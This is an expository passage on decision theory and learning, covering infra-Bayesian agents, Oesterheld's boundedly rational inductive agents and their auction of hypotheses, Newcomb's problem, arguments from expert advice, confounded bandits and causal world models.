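In the other comparison, one lever pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent does not know which is which. In risky worlds, the better lever is also a trap, with a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian assigns a prior probability to the world being risky, while the infra-Bayesian leaves that probability unspecified and prepares for the worse case. Regret is again the shortfall from the optimal policy. The reported figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of the loss on each pull of the trapped lever.

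| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian with a prior of 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian with a prior of 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian with a prior of 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The Bayesians in the table always choose the lever that currently looks best. Thompson sampling, a common method of exploring at random in proportion to one's beliefs, hardly helped the Bayesian with the wrong prior, whose median regret was still 595.2. The infra-Bayesian matches a Bayesian with a correct prior when most worlds are risky, and avoids the disaster that a badly wrong prior brings. When most worlds are safe, its median regret is about a hundred times that of the Bayesian with the correct prior, because it gives up 0.4 in nearly every round to avoid a trap that most of those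 worlds don't contain.

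## Judging a learner only by rewards it received

Oesterheld and colleagues propose a standard of rationality that compares the rewards an agent received with the rewards she expected. Unlike a regret calculation, it does not need the payoffs of acts she did not take, and it leaves them undefined. It also does not need a full description of the predictor, which the infra-Bayesian program needed.

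In each round the agent faces a finite set of options, takes one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The options may change between rounds and may depend on her earlier choices, but she cares only about the current round's reward. She also has a set of hypotheses. Each is a program that, in every round, outputs a recommended option and a promised reward for taking it. The set might contain every program that runs within some time limit.

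Part of the motivation comes from choices that involve no predictor. Suppose one option pays the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π and the other pays 0.6 for certain. The usual theory assumes that a rational agent knows every mathematical truth, so it implies only that the agent should work out the digit and then choose. Working it out is probably beyond any computer, and taking the 0.6 seems sensible. Oesterheld and colleagues want a theory that can explain why.

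### Promises and records

Before each reward rₜ arrives, the agent states an estimate of it, eₜ. The first condition is that she must not overestimate on average in the long run. As T grows,

(1/T) Σₜ (eₜ − rₜ)

must shrink to zero or below. This is easy to satisfy on its own, since an agent who always estimates 0 can choose however she likes.

The second condition ties her estimates to the hypotheses. Let hₜ be the reward that a hypothesis promises in round t. It outpromises the agent if hₜ > eₜ. She tests it by taking the option it recommends, and its record is the sum of

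rₜ − hₜ

over its tests so far. If a hypothesis outpromises her in infinitely many rounds, its record in those rounds must fall towards minus infinity. She may therefore go on rejecting an attractive promise only if she keeps testing the hypothesis and it keeps disappointing her. An agent who meets both conditions is a boundedly rational inductive agent.

In the adversarial offer, the first option gives a reward of 1/2, and the second gives nothing whenever the agent takes it. Consider the hypothesis that always recommends the first option and promises 1/2. The reward always matches the promise, so the hypothesis's record stays at zero however often she tests it. It can therefore promise more than she estimates only finitely many times, so from some round onwards her estimate is always at least 1/2. Since she does not overestimate, her average reward must reach 1/2, which is possible only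 if she takes the first option in nearly every round. A rival hypothesis might recommend the second option and promise 1, but its record falls by 1 with every test.

An agent who alternates between the options has lower external regret, but her average reward is only 1/4. The hypothesis with the perfect record always promises more than that, so she fails the new standard.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that a simpler rule, following whichever hypothesis has brought the highest average reward in its tests, can favour the worse hypothesis. In a small version of their example, each option is a number and pays that number. The agent chooses between 0.3 and 0.4 in odd rounds and between 0.6 and 0.9 in even rounds. One hypothesis always recommends the larger number, while another recommends the smallest number above 1/2 if there is one. If she tests the first only in odd rounds and the second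 only in even rounds, the first averages 0.4 and the second 0.6, although the first gives better advice. Promises remove this distortion because the first hypothesis can promise 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.9 in even ones, and it keeps those promises whenever she tests it. To earn as much as it promises, she has to take the larger number nearly every time.

### An auction between hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues show that an agent can meet both conditions by running an auction in every round:

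1. Each hypothesis has some virtual wealth, starting at zero. It bids the reward it promises or all its wealth, whichever is less.
2. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and adopts its bid as her estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives an allowance. In round n, hypothesis number i might get 1/(n × i²).

Suppose there are only two hypotheses for the adversarial offer, a risky one that recommends the second option and promises 1, and a safe one that recommends the first option and promises 1/2. If the risky one wins the opening tie, the auction begins as follows.

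| Round | Wealth, risky and safe | Bids, risky and safe | Winner | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | Risky | 0 |
| 2 | 1 and 0.25 | 1 and 0.25 | Risky | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 and 0.38 | 0.50 and 0.38 | Risky | 0 |
| 4 | 0.33 and 0.46 | 0.33 and 0.46 | Safe | 1/2 |
| 5 | 0.58 and 0.56 | 0.58 and 0.50 | Risky | 0 |
| 6 | 0.20 and 0.61 | 0.20 and 0.50 | Safe | 1/2 |

The risky hypothesis wins again in rounds 8 and 13, each time after its allowances have built up to just over 1/2, and the gaps between its wins keep growing. It wins 19 of the first 10,000 rounds, and the agent's average reward is 0.499.

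The proof that the auction works consists mostly of tracking the hypotheses' total wealth. No hypothesis can bid more than it has, so total wealth never becomes negative. Total wealth equals all the allowances so far, plus the agent's rewards, minus her estimates. Her estimates therefore cannot exceed her rewards by more than the total allowances. Under the formula above, the allowances total about 16 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.0016 a round, even with infinitely many hypotheses. This average shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

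For the second condition, suppose a hypothesis outpromises the agent. Her estimate is the winning bid, so the hypothesis must have bid less than it promised, which means its wealth was below 1. Its allowances add up to infinity over time, so if it keeps outpromising her, it must have lost an unlimited amount in the rounds it won, and its record must have fallen at least as far.

The auction needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses, but the agent cannot manage with the same amount. If she could, one hypothesis could compute her choice in each round, recommend something else and promise a reward of 1, and she would never test it.

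### Guaranteed payoffs and one-boxing

The argument about the adversarial offer generalises. Suppose that in every round some option pays at least Lₜ whenever the agent takes it, and that some hypothesis can identify the option and calculate Lₜ. Then in the long run her average reward is at least the average of Lₜ. To prove this, Oesterheld and colleagues consider the hypothesis that recommends this option and promises Lₜ. Its record can never be negative, so it outpromises her only finitely often. Since she does not overestimate, her average reward in the long run must be at least the average of what it promises. So nobody can drain money from her indefinitely if she can always take a sure amount instead.

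In repeated Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, one-boxing always pays the learner $1,000,000. The theorem therefore requires her to average $1,000,000, which she can do only by one-boxing in nearly every round. A hypothesis that recommends two-boxing and promises $1,001,000 falls short by $1,000,000 in each test. If the predictor is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, a companion theorem about random payoffs guarantees her an average of $990,000, which again requires her to one-box.

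She also does well in the variant where no-regret learners end up with a reward of 0.25 a round. If she chooses without randomising, she gets a reward of 0.75 whenever she takes option 1 and 0.25 whenever she takes option 2, so she learns to take option 1.

As with Kosoy's learner, these results depend on the predictor foreseeing the act itself. Suppose it reads only the agent's overall probability of one-boxing, and she tests hypotheses at random moments. If she one-boxed almost always, her rare tests of two-boxing would yield nearly $1,001,000 on average. The record of a hypothesis that recommends two-boxing and promises $1,000,500 would then keep rising. To meet the standard, she would have to average at least $1,000,500, which is more than one-boxing can yield, so she cannot settle on one-boxing. Hidden randomness can therefore change what an agent learns under the new standard, even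 though the standard, unlike no-regret learning, does not require it.

### When two such agents play each other

In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, each player gets 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. No-regret learners end up defecting, but two boundedly rational inductive agents may not.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a "folk theorem" about such pairs. A player's guaranteed minimum is the most she can be sure of getting from a single fixed move. Here it is 1/3. For any pattern of play that gives both players more than their minimum, there are two boundedly rational inductive agents whose play settles arbitrarily close to it. Conversely, by the theorem on guaranteed payoffs, each agent averages at least her minimum in the long run, as long as her hypotheses include the simplest ones.

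The proof sustains cooperation through the timing of the tests. Suppose both agents always estimate 0.5 and cooperate in 95% of rounds, without testing anything. In the remaining rounds, which they pick with a shared random device, one of them tries out a move while the other defects. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 1 is tested only in those rounds, where it earns 1/3, so its record keeps falling. Both agents average at least 0.63, so neither overestimates. The agents care only about the present round, and they keep cooperating because defection has done badly in every test. In the better-known folk theorems for repeated games, players cooperate because they fear later punishment.

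The same freedom allows much worse outcomes. Two agents may both defect in 99% of rounds and cooperate in the rest, averaging about 0.337 each. Or they may cooperate in 60% of rounds while one exploits the other in the remaining 40%, so that the exploiter averages 0.8 and the other 0.4. Oesterheld and colleagues present the theorem as good news because it allows cooperation, but it gives no reason to expect cooperation rather than something close to mutual defection.

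In an interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld discussed whether agents are likelier to learn to cooperate or defect. An agent who plays an exact copy of herself will learn to cooperate, because a hypothesis that wins her auction by recommending defection also wins her copy's auction, and both get 1/3. But the two can act differently if their hypotheses randomise or base recommendations on something only one agent sees, such as the colour of a spot on the wall. Then an agent who tests defection often faces a cooperator and gets 1, just as an agent whose tests of two-boxing are hidden finds a full box. In Oesterheld's experiments, which used fairly simple hypotheses, the agents generally learned to defect. Oesterheld was unsure whether agents could learn to cooperate without someone tuning their auctions to be near-exact copies.

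*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives a Bayesian account of how twins can come to cooperate. When an agent considers a move she never makes, she asks what it would imply about the other player's policy, whereas in a correlated equilibrium she assumes that the others would carry on as before. If both agents share suitable priors, they converge to mutual cooperation. Such agents need beliefs about how their policies are linked. A boundedly rational inductive agent doesn't need these beliefs, but she has to try a move to find out what happens when she makes it.

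### How long the long run is

Both conditions concern only the limit, so they permit any behaviour over a finite period. An agent could two-box for the first billion rounds and still meet the standard, and nobody could tell from a finite record that she had failed it. Regret bounds are more informative because they apply after a finite number of rounds.

Oesterheld and colleagues accept that their agents behave reasonably only in the limit. They think no theory could specify exactly what odds a reasoner with limited computing power should accept on a mathematical conjecture that is new to her. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and colleagues instead sought the best program within a limited class for a given environment. Such a program would do well from the start but is generally hard to find.

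Oesterheld explained to Filan that how quickly an auction learns depends on how soon a good hypothesis gets enough money and how much money goes to bad ones. With the allowances above, hypothesis number ten receives about 0.1 in the first 10,000 rounds, and would need about 10⁴³ rounds to accumulate 1 from allowances alone. It can gain money much sooner if its rivals bid so low that it wins a few rounds cheaply. Larger allowances would also help, but they would let bad hypotheses win more often.

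The bad tests never stop entirely. An agent who bets on fair coin flips will still occasionally act on an absurd hypothesis about them. Oesterheld contrasts this with forecasting, where one can check an adviser's predictions without acting on them. Someone who ignores advice to exercise more never learns whether it was good. A no-regret learner who sees only her own payoffs must also give up some reward to explore, so this weakness is not specific to the new standard. But a standard that requires endless tests is a poor guide where one test could be ruinous.

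### Looking one round ahead

The agent's short horizon matters more when the predictor relies on her past choices. Suppose it fills the opaque box if she one-boxed in the previous round. A hypothesis can then recommend two-boxing every time and accurately promise $1,001,000 after a round of one-boxing and $1,000 after a round of two-boxing. To match these promises on average, she must two-box in nearly every round, so she ends up with $1,000 a round when she could have had $1,000,000. A no-regret learner does the same, for much the same reason.

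Oesterheld and colleagues deliberately restrict their theory to the present round. If the task has separate episodes, the agent can treat a plan for a whole episode as a single option, and the theorems apply unchanged. For a task that never resets, Oesterheld suggested to Filan that hypotheses could bid for the discounted sum of future rewards, which the winner would receive over time. But a hypothesis with a good hundred-step plan would then have to account for the chance that a bad one outbids it at step fifty.

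*The Hyena problem in long-term planning* considers letting a hypothesis buy the right to a whole sequence of acts, and finds a problem whether or not others can force it to sell. Suppose an act leads to a coin toss on day 2 and a reward on day 3 of 15 after heads or 5 after tails. A contract for this act is worth 10 on average. If a higher bid forces a sale, a "hyena" can wait for the toss, then offer just over 10 after heads and nothing after tails. The original buyer then gets about 10 or 5, an average of 7.5, and will not bid more than that, so the agent may choose some other act worth only 8. The buyer could protect itself with bids that depend on the coin, but it would then have to track many details that do not affect the average. If nobody can force a sale, a hypothesis that starts rich can buy up long contracts cheaply and use the income to keep better hypotheses out.

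### Correlations found in tests

When experts advise a no-regret learner, she learns to do about as well as the best single expert overall. Advisers can specialise more if they promise rewards. For example, a chess adviser who understands only endgames can promise high rewards in endgames and nothing elsewhere, and a boundedly rational inductive agent will learn to follow that adviser in endgames, using only the rewards she herself receives.

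Ignoring the rewards of untaken options is a disadvantage when the learner can find out what they were. Suppose a driver hears every evening how long each route took. A no-regret learner can use all these figures directly. A boundedly rational inductive agent can use them too, because the promises her hypotheses make can depend on them, but she can't count them for or against any hypothesis. If a hypothesis keeps promising a fast journey on a route that is always jammed, she has to keep driving that route from time to time, even though she already knows the result.

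Causal decision theorists have the more basic complaint that the standard treats the million that accompanies one-boxing as a reason to one-box, whether or not one-boxing causes it. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, gives the background to judging a learner by the rewards it received. Nobody can test a claim about what an untaken act would have brought, but a learner can still repeat acts that were followed by high rewards in similar problems, and a learner who does so behaves as evidential decision theory recommends. Oesterheld and colleagues agree that their agents generally behave as that theory recommends. They add that, to their knowledge, decision theorists have not formally explained where the conditional probabilities the theory requires should come from, and that their own agents learn without these probabilities.

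This reply explains why a learner with nothing but her own rewards might rely on correlations. It gives her no reason to continue once she knows how the boxes work, and XOR blackmail shows that relying on correlations can cost her money by anyone's reckoning. If she decides each time a letter arrives, she never finds termites after paying. She therefore receives the reward promised by the hypothesis that recommends paying, and the standard requires her to pay, although a policy of refusing would save her $990 a round on average. She would learn to refuse if she had to choose a policy before knowing whether a letter was coming, because her records would then include the rounds without letters. The two conditions apply equally well to both ways of dividing up her decisions, so they give no reason to prefer either.

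## What to learn from an expert who knows the causal structure

A learner who sees only her own rewards has to rely on correlations, but an agent can often consult, watch or at least imagine someone who knows more. Two-boxers have long argued that imagining such an expert is enough to settle Newcomb's problem.

### The friend who can see inside

In Slate's *Thinking inside the boxes* (2002), the boxes have glass backs and the agent's spouse can see inside. Nozick described a similar setup in 1974, when he answered readers' letters in Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. A physicist had compared the opaque box to an electron passing through two slits, and suggested that the box might be neither full nor empty until someone opens it. Nozick replied that the problem seems no different if the far side of the box is transparent and someone has been staring into it for a week.

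The argument from the friend has four premises:

1. The friend wants what the agent wants, and knows what is in the opaque box.
2. If she sees the million, she will want the agent to take both boxes and get $1,001,000. If she sees nothing, she will want the agent to take both boxes and get $1,000.
3. The agent can work this out without hearing from her.
4. An agent who knows what a better-informed person with her own goals would want her to do should do it.

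Regret is how much an agent loses by ignoring this friend, who would recommend whichever act has the highest payoff in the actual state of the world. Two-boxing has no regret whether the box is full or empty, so the agent can follow the friend's advice before hearing it. In most problems, the advice would depend on what the friend saw. Minimax regret then minimises the most an agent can lose by acting without the advice.

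Nozick supported two-boxing with a medical example. A man knows that his father was either S, who died in his thirties of an inherited disease, or T, who was healthy. The gene for the disease also inclines people towards scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but choosing an academic career would be evidence that S was his father. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for this reason, because the man's choice cannot change who his father was. A doctor who knew whether S or T was the father would advise the man to go to graduate school either way.

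Nozick also warned that a clear case cannot settle a harder one merely by resembling it. An evidential decision theorist might say that the man can already feel whether he has scholarly inclinations, so his choice adds little to what he knows. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice remains informative whatever she notices about herself. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to the magazine, 89 favoured one-boxing and 37 two-boxing.

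### Averaging over what the expert might know

The evidential decision theorist replies that the agent hasn't heard from the friend, and that the agent's choice is evidence about what the friend has seen. There is a 99% chance that the friend is looking at a million dollars if the agent one-boxes, and a 99% chance that she is looking at an empty box if the agent two-boxes. The friend advises everyone to take both boxes, but before she looks, she should hope that the agent will take only one.

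Both formulas for expected utility can be read as ways of deferring to an expert. Someone who knows the true dependency hypothesis K values act A at u(A, K). An agent who doesn't know K has to average these values:

U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A, K)

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) · u(A, K)

Schwarz, in *One-boxing and objective consequentialism*, recalls Lewis's observation that an act's causal and evidential values plausibly coincide given a dependency hypothesis. The two theories therefore agree about what the expert would say, but differ in how they weight the possible experts. Causal decision theory gives each possible expert the same weight for both acts, while evidential decision theory weights each expert by how likely the agent is to be dealing with that expert, given that she performs the act.

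Deference alone does not decide between the two, but the fourth premise is still hard to reject. If the friend could speak, even a committed one-boxer would do as she says, since he would then know what the boxes contain. He must explain why he should ignore advice that he can predict with certainty and would follow if he heard it.

*Two-boxing is irrational* objects instead to the two-boxer's aim. She cannot say that she is trying to get as much money as possible, because she expects only $1,000 and believes that one-boxers get a million. She must be aiming to get more than she would have got by one-boxing. According to the paper, a comparative aim like this justifies an act only if it leads to an aim that can be stated without the comparison. Suppose a businessman wants to earn more than his rival would have earned in his place, and thinks that the rival would have earned $1,000,000. His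 aim is then to earn more than $1,000,000, which rules out an easy deal worth $900,000. An honest deal worth $2,000,000 and a dishonest one worth $3,000,000 would both meet this aim, so it gives him no reason to choose one over the other.

Once the two-boxer has decided, she believes the opaque box is empty and she would have got nothing by one-boxing. Her plain aim is then to get more than nothing. The paper argues that she can't deny she will achieve this if she one-boxes, because all her evidence still indicates that one-boxers get a million. If this argument worked, it would count against regret minimisation in general, since low regret is also a comparative aim. But it relies on what she should expect *if* she one-boxes, given the predictor's record. A causal decision theorist thinks this is the wrong question to ask about a box whose contents are already settled.

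### Following only part of the advice

Two-boxers can't accept the simplest form of the argument from the friend either. An example from Spencer and Wells, two-boxers who reject the usual dominance argument, shows the problem. An agent can press a white or a black button, each connected to a box. A predictor has put $100 in the box whose button it expected her not to press, and nothing in the other. She gets an extra $5 if she presses with her right hand, but the predictor foresees which button she presses 90% of the time when she uses her right hand and only 50% of the time when she uses her left.

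| | Chance of the $100 | Bonus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either button, right hand | 10% | $5 | $15 |
| Either button, left hand | 50% | $0 | $50 |

A friend who could see into the boxes would tell the agent which button has the money and to press it with her right hand. The agent can't predict which button the friend would name, but she can predict the advice to use her right hand. If she follows only that advice, she averages $15, instead of $50 with her left hand. Spencer and Wells conclude that she should use her left hand, although each left-handed press pays $5 less than a right-handed press of the same button.

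They therefore restrict the principle. An option's actual value is the value of what would happen if the agent took it. If the agent can know which option has the highest actual value, and could still know this after deciding to take it, she must take it. Two-boxing meets this condition in Newcomb's problem, but no option meets it in the button game, because deciding to press the white button with her right hand gives the agent reason to think that the money is behind the black one.

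This seems a better version of the argument from the friend, because it applies only when the agent can follow all of the friend's advice. It also means that regret should not guide the choice when the agent cannot identify the best act. Spencer and Wells recommend a left-handed press even though each one is certain to leave a regret of at least $5.

### Whether there is a fact about which act is best

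A one-boxer can resist this version by denying that the friend knows which option is objectively best. Ahmed suggested to Spencer and Wells that one-boxers could imagine a different expert, who knows every relevant fact that is evidentially independent of the agent's choice. In Newcomb's problem this expert would not know whether the box is full, since that is correlated with the choice, but would know whether the prediction is "right" or "wrong", the two columns of the second regret table. If it is right, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. The expert is peculiar because they must not look into the box. Anyone who knew both its contents and whether the prediction was right could deduce what the agent was about to do.

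Spencer and Wells object that this expert misidentifies the best option in other cases. Suppose an agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. If the predictor expected her to take one of the boxes, it put $100 in the other. If it expected her to take the envelope, it put $50 in each box. Now suppose box A contains $100. Box A seems obviously the best choice objectively, even if a sensible agent who doesn't know what it contains would take the envelope. The proposed expert can't know what is in the boxes either, so it would call the envelope best.

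Ahmed and Spencer (2019) reach a more general result in *Objective Value Is Always Newcombizable*. If options have objective values, it should always be permissible to take an option when one is certain that it has the highest value. They argue that evidential decision theory sometimes forbids this, however one understands objective value. As in Newcomb's problem, an agent may be certain that option A is worth slightly more than option B, while also thinking that both are probably worth little if she takes A and a great deal if she takes B. Evidential decision theory then recommends B.

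Ahmed and Spencer disagree about what follows. One is inclined to reject evidential decision theory, and the other to reject objective values. Schwarz illustrates the difficulty of accepting both with a morally perfect agent whose boxes contain moral value instead of money. The agent knows that she objectively ought to take both boxes, but under evidential decision theory she is irrational if she does. Schwarz accepts that this is unappealing but not contradictory.

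Rejecting objective values creates a problem for anyone who also wants to use regret, because if no option has a value independent of the agent's evidence, there is no shortfall for the friend to see. An evidential decision theorist who rejects them can still compare average rewards, but she can't say how much a particular two-boxer gained or lost by two-boxing.

### When the agent knows something the expert does not

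Deference to an expert is normally conditional, because the agent may have evidence the expert lacks. *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price 2011) starts from Lewis's account of chance. Lewis thought a person who knows the chance of an event should be exactly that confident that it will happen, unless she has "inadmissible" evidence, such as a reliable crystal ball showing the outcome.

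Suppose someone may bet on a fair coin, winning $100 on heads and losing $50 on tails. Going by the chances, the bet is worth $25. Now a reliable seer tells her that the coin lands tails for 99% of the people who accept. If she lets this override the chances, the bet is worth

0.01 × $100 − 0.99 × $50 = −$48.50.

An expert on coins would tell the agent to accept the bet, since betting does not affect the coin. Price argues that in problems of this kind, Lewis's advice about crystal balls conflicts with his own causal decision theory. Following the crystal ball amounts to following evidential decision theory.

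Price's remedy builds on the philosopher Ned Hall's proposal to treat all evidence as admissible. On Hall's view, a reliable crystal ball shows that the chances are odd, not that one should ignore them. Price treats causation in the same way, holding that causal beliefs, by their meaning, constrain how confident an agent should be of an outcome given her act. This implies that in the most supernatural versions of Newcomb's problem the causal relations are strange and she should one-box, while in realistic versions she should follow causal decision theory. Price expects both sides to complain at first that he has only changed the meaning of "causation".

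The coin example limits how far an agent should defer to someone who understands the mechanism but hasn't seen the result. It does not obviously affect the case of the friend behind the box, who has seen it. Someone who could see how the coin was going to land would recommend the bet only if it was going to land heads, so the agent could not know in advance what she would advise. The friend's case also makes Price's view harder to apply to Newcomb's problem. If the agent's choice counts as bringing about what is in the box, it must also count as bringing about what the friend saw there a week ago.

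### Knowing the contents and knowing the rule

The friend knows what is in the box, but an insider who has worked with the predictor knows how it decides what to put there, and can give advice that the friend can't. This difference matters most when the agent can still influence the predictor.

| Problem | Friend who sees the present state | Insider who advises before play begins |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, played once | Take both boxes | Become someone who will one-box |
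| Box full if the agent one-boxed in the previous round | Take both boxes | One-box in every round but the last |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse to pay | Refuse to pay |

In the second problem, an agent who cares about later rounds will lose by following the advice of a friend who considers only the present box. That advice is the benchmark for external regret, and the insider's is the benchmark for policy regret. If the friend also knew the rule, she would change her advice, because a complete dependency hypothesis includes the effect of today's act on tomorrow's box.

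If the insider arrives after the predictor has filled the box for a single game, a causal decision theorist will say it is too late for advice about policies. In XOR blackmail, where a letter asks a homeowner for $1,000, both experts advise against paying. Their advice helps the learner at the end of the last section, whose own records favoured paying.

An expert might also score the agent's act instead of advising her. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* considers an AI agent that tries to get a high score from an overseer, and describes it as "guided by two decision theories", its own and the overseer's. If the overseer in Newcomb's problem looks into the box and scores each act by what it pays, an evidential agent one-boxes and a causal agent two-boxes, just as they would for money. The agent's own decision theory still determines the choice, even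 though the overseer knows what the box contains.

Now suppose the overseer doesn't look inside the box and scores each act by its evidential expected utility. One-boxing always scores 990,000 and two-boxing 11,000. Since the agent's act causes its score, even a causal agent will one-box. If the overseer instead uses causal expected utility with a fixed probability that the box is full, two-boxing always scores 1,000 more, and even an evidential agent will two-box. An expert who scores acts therefore passes on her decision theory more reliably if she doesn't look.

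### Copying what an expert does

A learner who can't ask an expert for advice may still be able to watch her at work. But when a predictor is involved, copying her can go badly wrong even if she is competent and honest. Suppose the predictor relies on reputation, and an expert who has one-boxed for years takes both boxes on her last visit. She leaves with $1,001,000 because the predictor expected her to one-box. An imitator who also takes both boxes gets only $1,000 if the predictor expected him to two-box.

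Copying the expert's earlier behaviour does not help the learner on the first day, because he one-boxes and finds the box empty. If the predictor updates its forecast after each round, he can earn the million from the next day onwards. He then benefits from copying the expert's policy, but only because the predictor applies the same rule to both of them.

The expert may also act on facts that the imitator cannot see. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Elias Bareinboim, Andrew Forney and Judea Pearl, 2015) illustrates this with a "greedy casino" that has two kinds of slot machine. The casino has found that the kind a player is drawn to depends on whether she is drunk and whether the machines are blinking. The machines detect both conditions and adjust their chances of paying out. The four combinations of these conditions are equally common.

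| | Sober, no blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, no blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 10% (favoured) | 50% | 40% | 20% (favoured) |
| Second machine | 50% | 10% (favoured) | 20% (favoured) | 40% |

Players who follow their inclination win 15% of the time. The law requires machines to pay out at least 30% of the time, so an inspector tests the machines by assigning players to them at random. Each machine pays out 30% of the time, and the casino passes. A learner who ignores her inclination when picking machines also wins 30% of the time. Both machines pay her the same on average, so she has no external regret to reduce in the long run.

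Bareinboim and colleagues propose what they call the regret decision criterion. Before acting, the player notes which machine she is about to choose. She then asks what each machine would pay someone with that inclination, and picks the better one. In symbols, if x is the machine she is inclined to play, she chooses the a that maximises

E[r(a) | inclined to x].

A player drawn to the first machine is either sober with no lights blinking or drunk with lights blinking. The first machine then pays out 15% of the time on average and the second 45%. These figures reverse if she is drawn to the second machine. She should therefore always play the machine she is not drawn to, and will win 45% of the time.

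The criterion is closely related to swap regret. A player who follows her inclination has a swap regret of 0.30 a round, because she would have won three times as often by switching machines every time. The criterion lets her make the switch before she plays. It also fits Joyce's view that a causal decision theorist should treat her own inclinations as evidence before she acts.

The trick works because the casino predicts the player's inclination, not her final choice. Several of Nozick's correspondents hoped to do the same in Newcomb's problem by setting out to one-box and changing their minds at the last minute. Nozick thought they underestimated the predictor. If the casino could foresee that a player would reverse her inclination, it would lower the odds on the machine she ended up choosing.

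An expert who could see the lights and judge her own sobriety would also win 45% of the time. Over many rounds she would use each machine equally often, but an imitator who noticed only that would choose at random and win 30% of the time. If he also relied on records of ordinary players, he would wrongly conclude that both machines pay out only 15% of the time.

### Mistaking one's own acts for the expert's

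A learner trained on an expert's records can also go wrong when it begins to act for itself. Pedro Ortega and colleagues analysed this problem in *Shaking the Foundations* (2021) for AI models that learn to continue sequences of acts and observations. An expert's acts are evidence about what she knows. If the model treats its own acts as the same kind of evidence, it will draw conclusions as if those acts reflected an expert's knowledge, which it lacks.

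Suppose one lever pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the records come from an expert who picks the better lever 90% of the time. Someone who sees her pull the left lever should multiply the odds that it is the better one by 9. A failure should multiply those odds by 3/7, because the better lever fails 30% of the time and the worse one 70%. Now the model pulls the left lever at random and it fails. If the model counts its own pull as though the expert had chosen it, the odds change by a factor of

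9 × 3/7 ≈ 3.9.

The probability the model assigns to the left lever being better rises after each failure. Three failures in a row raise it from 50% to about 98%, whereas it would fall to about 7% if the model learned only from the failures.

Ortega and colleagues' solution is to treat the model's own acts as interventions, meaning changes made from outside the system that carry no information about its hidden state. The model still learns from what follows its acts. In training, the expert can help by indicating what she would have done in the situations the learner's acts lead to.

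Causal and evidential decision theorists can both accept this solution for the levers. The expert's pulls were correlated with the better lever because she knew which it was, and the learner's pulls have no such correlation. Newcomb's problem is different because the agent's own choice is correlated with the contents of the box. A learner that models those contents as a hidden state and always treats its own acts as interventions will ignore this correlation and take both boxes. The lever example supports treating one's own acts as interventions only when the correlation disappears once the learner takes over from the expert.

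### Seeing the expert's results but not her acts

Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, reverse the usual situation. Their learner sees what an expert got but not what she did. The learner knows that the expert always takes the best act, and asks what the world would have to be like for the best act to produce these results. If θ stands for a possible world and a*(θ) for the best act in it, the learner updates by

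P(θ | results) ∝ P(θ) · Πᵢ P(resultᵢ | θ, a*(θ)).

Suppose in one world the left lever is best and pays out 90% of the time, while in the other the right lever is best and pays out 50% of the time. The learner considers the two worlds equally likely, then sees the expert win on nine of ten pulls. This is about 40 times more likely in the first world, so the learner should be 97.5% confident that the left lever is best, even without seeing which lever the expert pulled. But if the best lever pays out 70% of the time in both worlds, the learner can't tell from the expert's results which lever it is.

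Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove a regret bound that reflects this difference. A learner who uses Thompson sampling after studying the expert's results has an expected regret over T rounds of at most

C · √(T · (H − I)),

where C depends on the problem, H measures the initial uncertainty about which act is best, and I measures how much of that uncertainty the expert's results can be expected to remove. If they remove three-quarters of it, the bound falls by half. If they remove none, the learner must rely on experience. When the learner can use only one source in each round, either the expert's result or its own act and result, it should choose the one that is expected to reveal more about the best act.

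The method assumes that an act has the same distribution of results for the expert and the learner, but a predictor can make this assumption false. A learner who sees the expert leave with $1,001,000 can deduce that the expert took both boxes and the opaque one was full, since no other outcome pays that sum. The learner may then conclude that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. Jarne Ornia and colleagues also propose ways for a learner to judge whether an expert is trustworthy, but distrusting the expert would not help here because the expert has made no mistake. The learner has to include in θ the predictor's opinion of each person, and the expert's results are mainly evidence about the predictor's opinion of the expert.

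### When low regret requires a causal model

The casino and the levers suggest that a learner needs some knowledge of causes to do well when conditions change. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a theorem to this effect in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. It applies to an agent that has low regret in its original environment and after each of a large set of changes to it. Regret here is how far the agent's expected utility falls short of the best policy's in the same environment. From such an agent's choices, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the variables that affect its payoff, including which cause which and with what probabilities. The model becomes exact as regret goes to zero.

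The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a forecaster earns 1 for correctly predicting whether there will be a storm and 0 otherwise, and the chance of a storm is 80%. An experimenter announces that she will leave the weather alone with probability q and prevent any storm otherwise. The chance of a storm is now 0.8q, so an optimal forecaster predicts a storm only if q is above 0.625. The experimenter sees the forecaster switch at this point and calculates

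0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8,

which is the original chance of a storm.

The same method shows the direction of causation. Barometer readings and storms are correlated, but if the experimenter forces the needle down and tells the forecaster, the switching point stays at 0.625, which shows that the needle does not cause storms. A forecaster who had learned only the correlation would predict too many storms when the needle was forced down, and would have high regret.

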